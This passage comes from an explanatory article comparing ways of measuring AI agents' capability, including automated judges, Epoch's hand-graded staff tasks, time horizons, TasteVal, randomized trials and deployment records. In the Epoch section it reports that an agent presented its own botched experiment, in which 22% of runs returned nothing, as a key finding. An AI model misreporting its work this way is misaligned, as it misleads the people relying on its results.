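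Human reviewers are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which opened the files and assessed whether a client would accept them. The center adjusted the judge to match the reviewers' overall acceptance rate for four earlier models, but the judge accepted far too much of the work from newer models.

The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%, respectively. One of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs came with an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the design in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work agents are still bad at. The judge did better at ranking the models, and its order correlated with the reviewers' at 0.90. OpenAI also offers an automated grader for GDPval and warns that it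 can't fully replace experts. The grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

### Two models level on the index, 17 points apart on the job

In 2026, Epoch AI began testing models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. People grade the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

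Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Fable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

The ECI hid this difference partly because it averages over different strengths. Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Two models can therefore tie overall and still differ on jobs that depend mostly on one skill. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise ranked GPT-6.2 Astra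 first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

Epoch's staff also judge things that automatically scored benchmarks tend to miss. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still designed a graph too cluttered to read easily. The agents were generally better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgment. In November, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

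The hand-graded average also doesn't show how an agent's missed requirements are spread across tasks. An agent that meets every requirement on 80% of tasks and none on the rest scores 80%. An agent that meets 80% of the requirements on every task gets the same score, but someone has to repair everything it delivers. The top agents in Epoch's results are closer to the second. Hong and colleagues add that the requirements an agent meets may be the easier ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done.

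The finding that no model met the standard on any task also understates what models can do. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop each task that agents master, only tasks that agents fail will remain. The October test had only 11 tasks, which is too few to rank models precisely on office work in general but may be enough for Epoch to decide what to delegate.

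### Compute saved, time saved and time left alone

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a model does research. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so differences in programming skill mattered less. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

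This ratio has no ceiling, and doubling it halves the compute needed for an equally good result. But it applies only to research whose experiments need a lot of compute. A model can beat experts at choosing experiments, yet none of the models in Epoch's test could do its research tasks to an employee's standard. This may be because TasteVal tests only the choice of experiments and has a fixed agent run them, whereas Epoch grades the finished product.

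None of these measures shows whether people get more done with AI. Researchers can test that with a randomized trial, which measures how AI changes time or quality by letting chance decide who may use it, or for which tasks. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now seemed about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included the possibility of no speedup. METR considers this estimate unreliable because some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the benefit look smaller.

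Between these two experiments, the longest time horizon grew from about one hour to about five. The programmers' speed changed much less than fivefold, so a horizon can't be converted directly into time saved. People still have to describe the job, wait for the agent and check its work.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several problems that can spoil such trials. People in the control group may secretly use AI. If AI cuts the time for a task from 100 minutes to 70, but the control group uses it on a fifth of its tasks, the control group averages 94 minutes and the measured saving is 26% instead of 30%. The developer may also update the model halfway through, and newer models may have replaced it by the time the trial ends.

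Developers can also record how long agents work before a person steps in. In figures Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Code, its coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. These figures measure the agent's running time, not how long the task would take a person, so a model that did the same work twice as fast would appear half as autonomous.

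Interruptions also reflect how people choose to supervise. Experienced users were more likely than new users to let Claude Code act without approval for each action, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped checking every action and instead stepped in when something looked wrong. Running time increased smoothly across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the increase, along with better models.

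### Is twice the horizon twice the capability?

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, starting from the premise that a benchmark measures skill at its own questions, which is only a rough guide to what people care about. Benchmark scores usually still put models in the right order, but the gaps between scores may not match the gaps in the abilities people care about.

In 2026, the Remote Labor Index's automated judge scored Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 nearly equally, but human reviewers accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmarks to estimate how fast AI prices were falling at constant quality, and found a drop of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data barely changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it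 changed the price estimate by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of its original size.

The ECI appears to have equal steps because Epoch assumes that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis points out that other shapes could fit about as well and would space the models differently. The ECI also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Those from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and reasoning, where newer models are strongest. Lewis suspects that this could explain some of the ECI's 2024 acceleration, and that a similar change between METR's very short tasks and its longer ones could explain some of the acceleration in time horizons. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, but if he is right, the two measures confirm each other less strongly than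 they seem to.

On METR's tasks, the horizon roughly doubles with each extra six percentage points of overall score. Lewis suggests that this is because the time a task takes people grows exponentially with its difficulty. A child might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that a mathematician solves in an hour, but few people would say the mathematician is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, an exponential rise in the horizon could reflect linear progress in ability.

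Lewis also points out a problem with treating minutes as units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes were units of capability, the 426-minute gain would be a greater advance than all previous AI progress combined, which hardly anyone believes.

This argument counts against treating minutes as a measure of capability, but minutes can still help an employer choose jobs for an agent, because the employer can estimate how long a job takes, while nobody can estimate its ECI score. Lewis accepts that labour is priced by the hour but replies that horizons are only loosely linked to economic value, and METR's trials with programmers support his view.

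Even in these practical terms, the value of a doubling depends on whether the employer counts jobs or hours of work, a choice that doesn't require deciding what capability is. Suppose the jobs are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, with as many between one and two hours as between five and ten. Each doubling then adds the same number of jobs that the agent can do, but the jobs between five and ten hours contain five times as many hours of work as those between one and two. If doublings come at a steady rate, the number of jobs the agent can do grows linearly, while the total hours of work in those jobs grow exponentially.

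### Which measure for which question

| Measure | Depends on action vocabulary? | Human data needed | Ceiling | Meaning of equal gains | Link to real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | Strongly | None for puzzles; recorded solutions elsewhere | None | Equal numbers of steps, in one vocabulary | Weak |
| Time horizon | Slightly, through the tools people use | Timed attempts by skilled people | Longest tasks in the suite | Each doubling is twice the human time | Fair for self-contained software work, poor for mixed freelance work |
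| Success rate | Through step limits and the interface | Often none | 100% | Equal numbers of tasks from one benchmark | Depends on the tasks |
| ECI | Only through its benchmarks | None of its own | Rises with new benchmarks | Set by the statistical model | Indirect |
| GDPval | Little | Professional work and expert judges | 100% | More comparisons won or tied | Close for document work |
| Remote Labor Index | Little | Professional work and human reviewers | 100% | More projects accepted | Close for freelance projects |
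| TasteVal | Little, since one agent runs all experiments | Attempts by experts | None | Each doubling halves the compute | AI research only |
| Randomized trial | Little | People working with and without AI | No fixed ceiling | Equal savings of time or gains in quality | Direct, for those people and tools |
| Deployment record | Little for time, strongly for actions | Records of real use | None | Equal amounts of time without intervention | Direct, but mixes trust with ability |

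Step counts are best for testing whether a model can follow a known procedure without losing its place, provided the evaluator fixes the vocabulary. A time horizon is useful for estimating roughly how large a programming job to try giving an agent, or how that size has changed over several years. The ECI is more useful for comparing models that never took the same tests, though its general score is a poor guide to which of two leading models will do a particular job better.

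A company making that choice would learn more by grading a few of its own tasks by hand. The Remote Labor Index gives a first estimate for a company that mainly buys freelance work, GDPval for one that mainly buys documents, and TasteVal for a laboratory that wants to spend less on experiments. A success rate is enough for a narrow job that the company can check automatically, as long as models still score well below 100%. A randomized trial can show whether staff will finish sooner with AI, and deployment records can show how closely people supervise the agents they already use.
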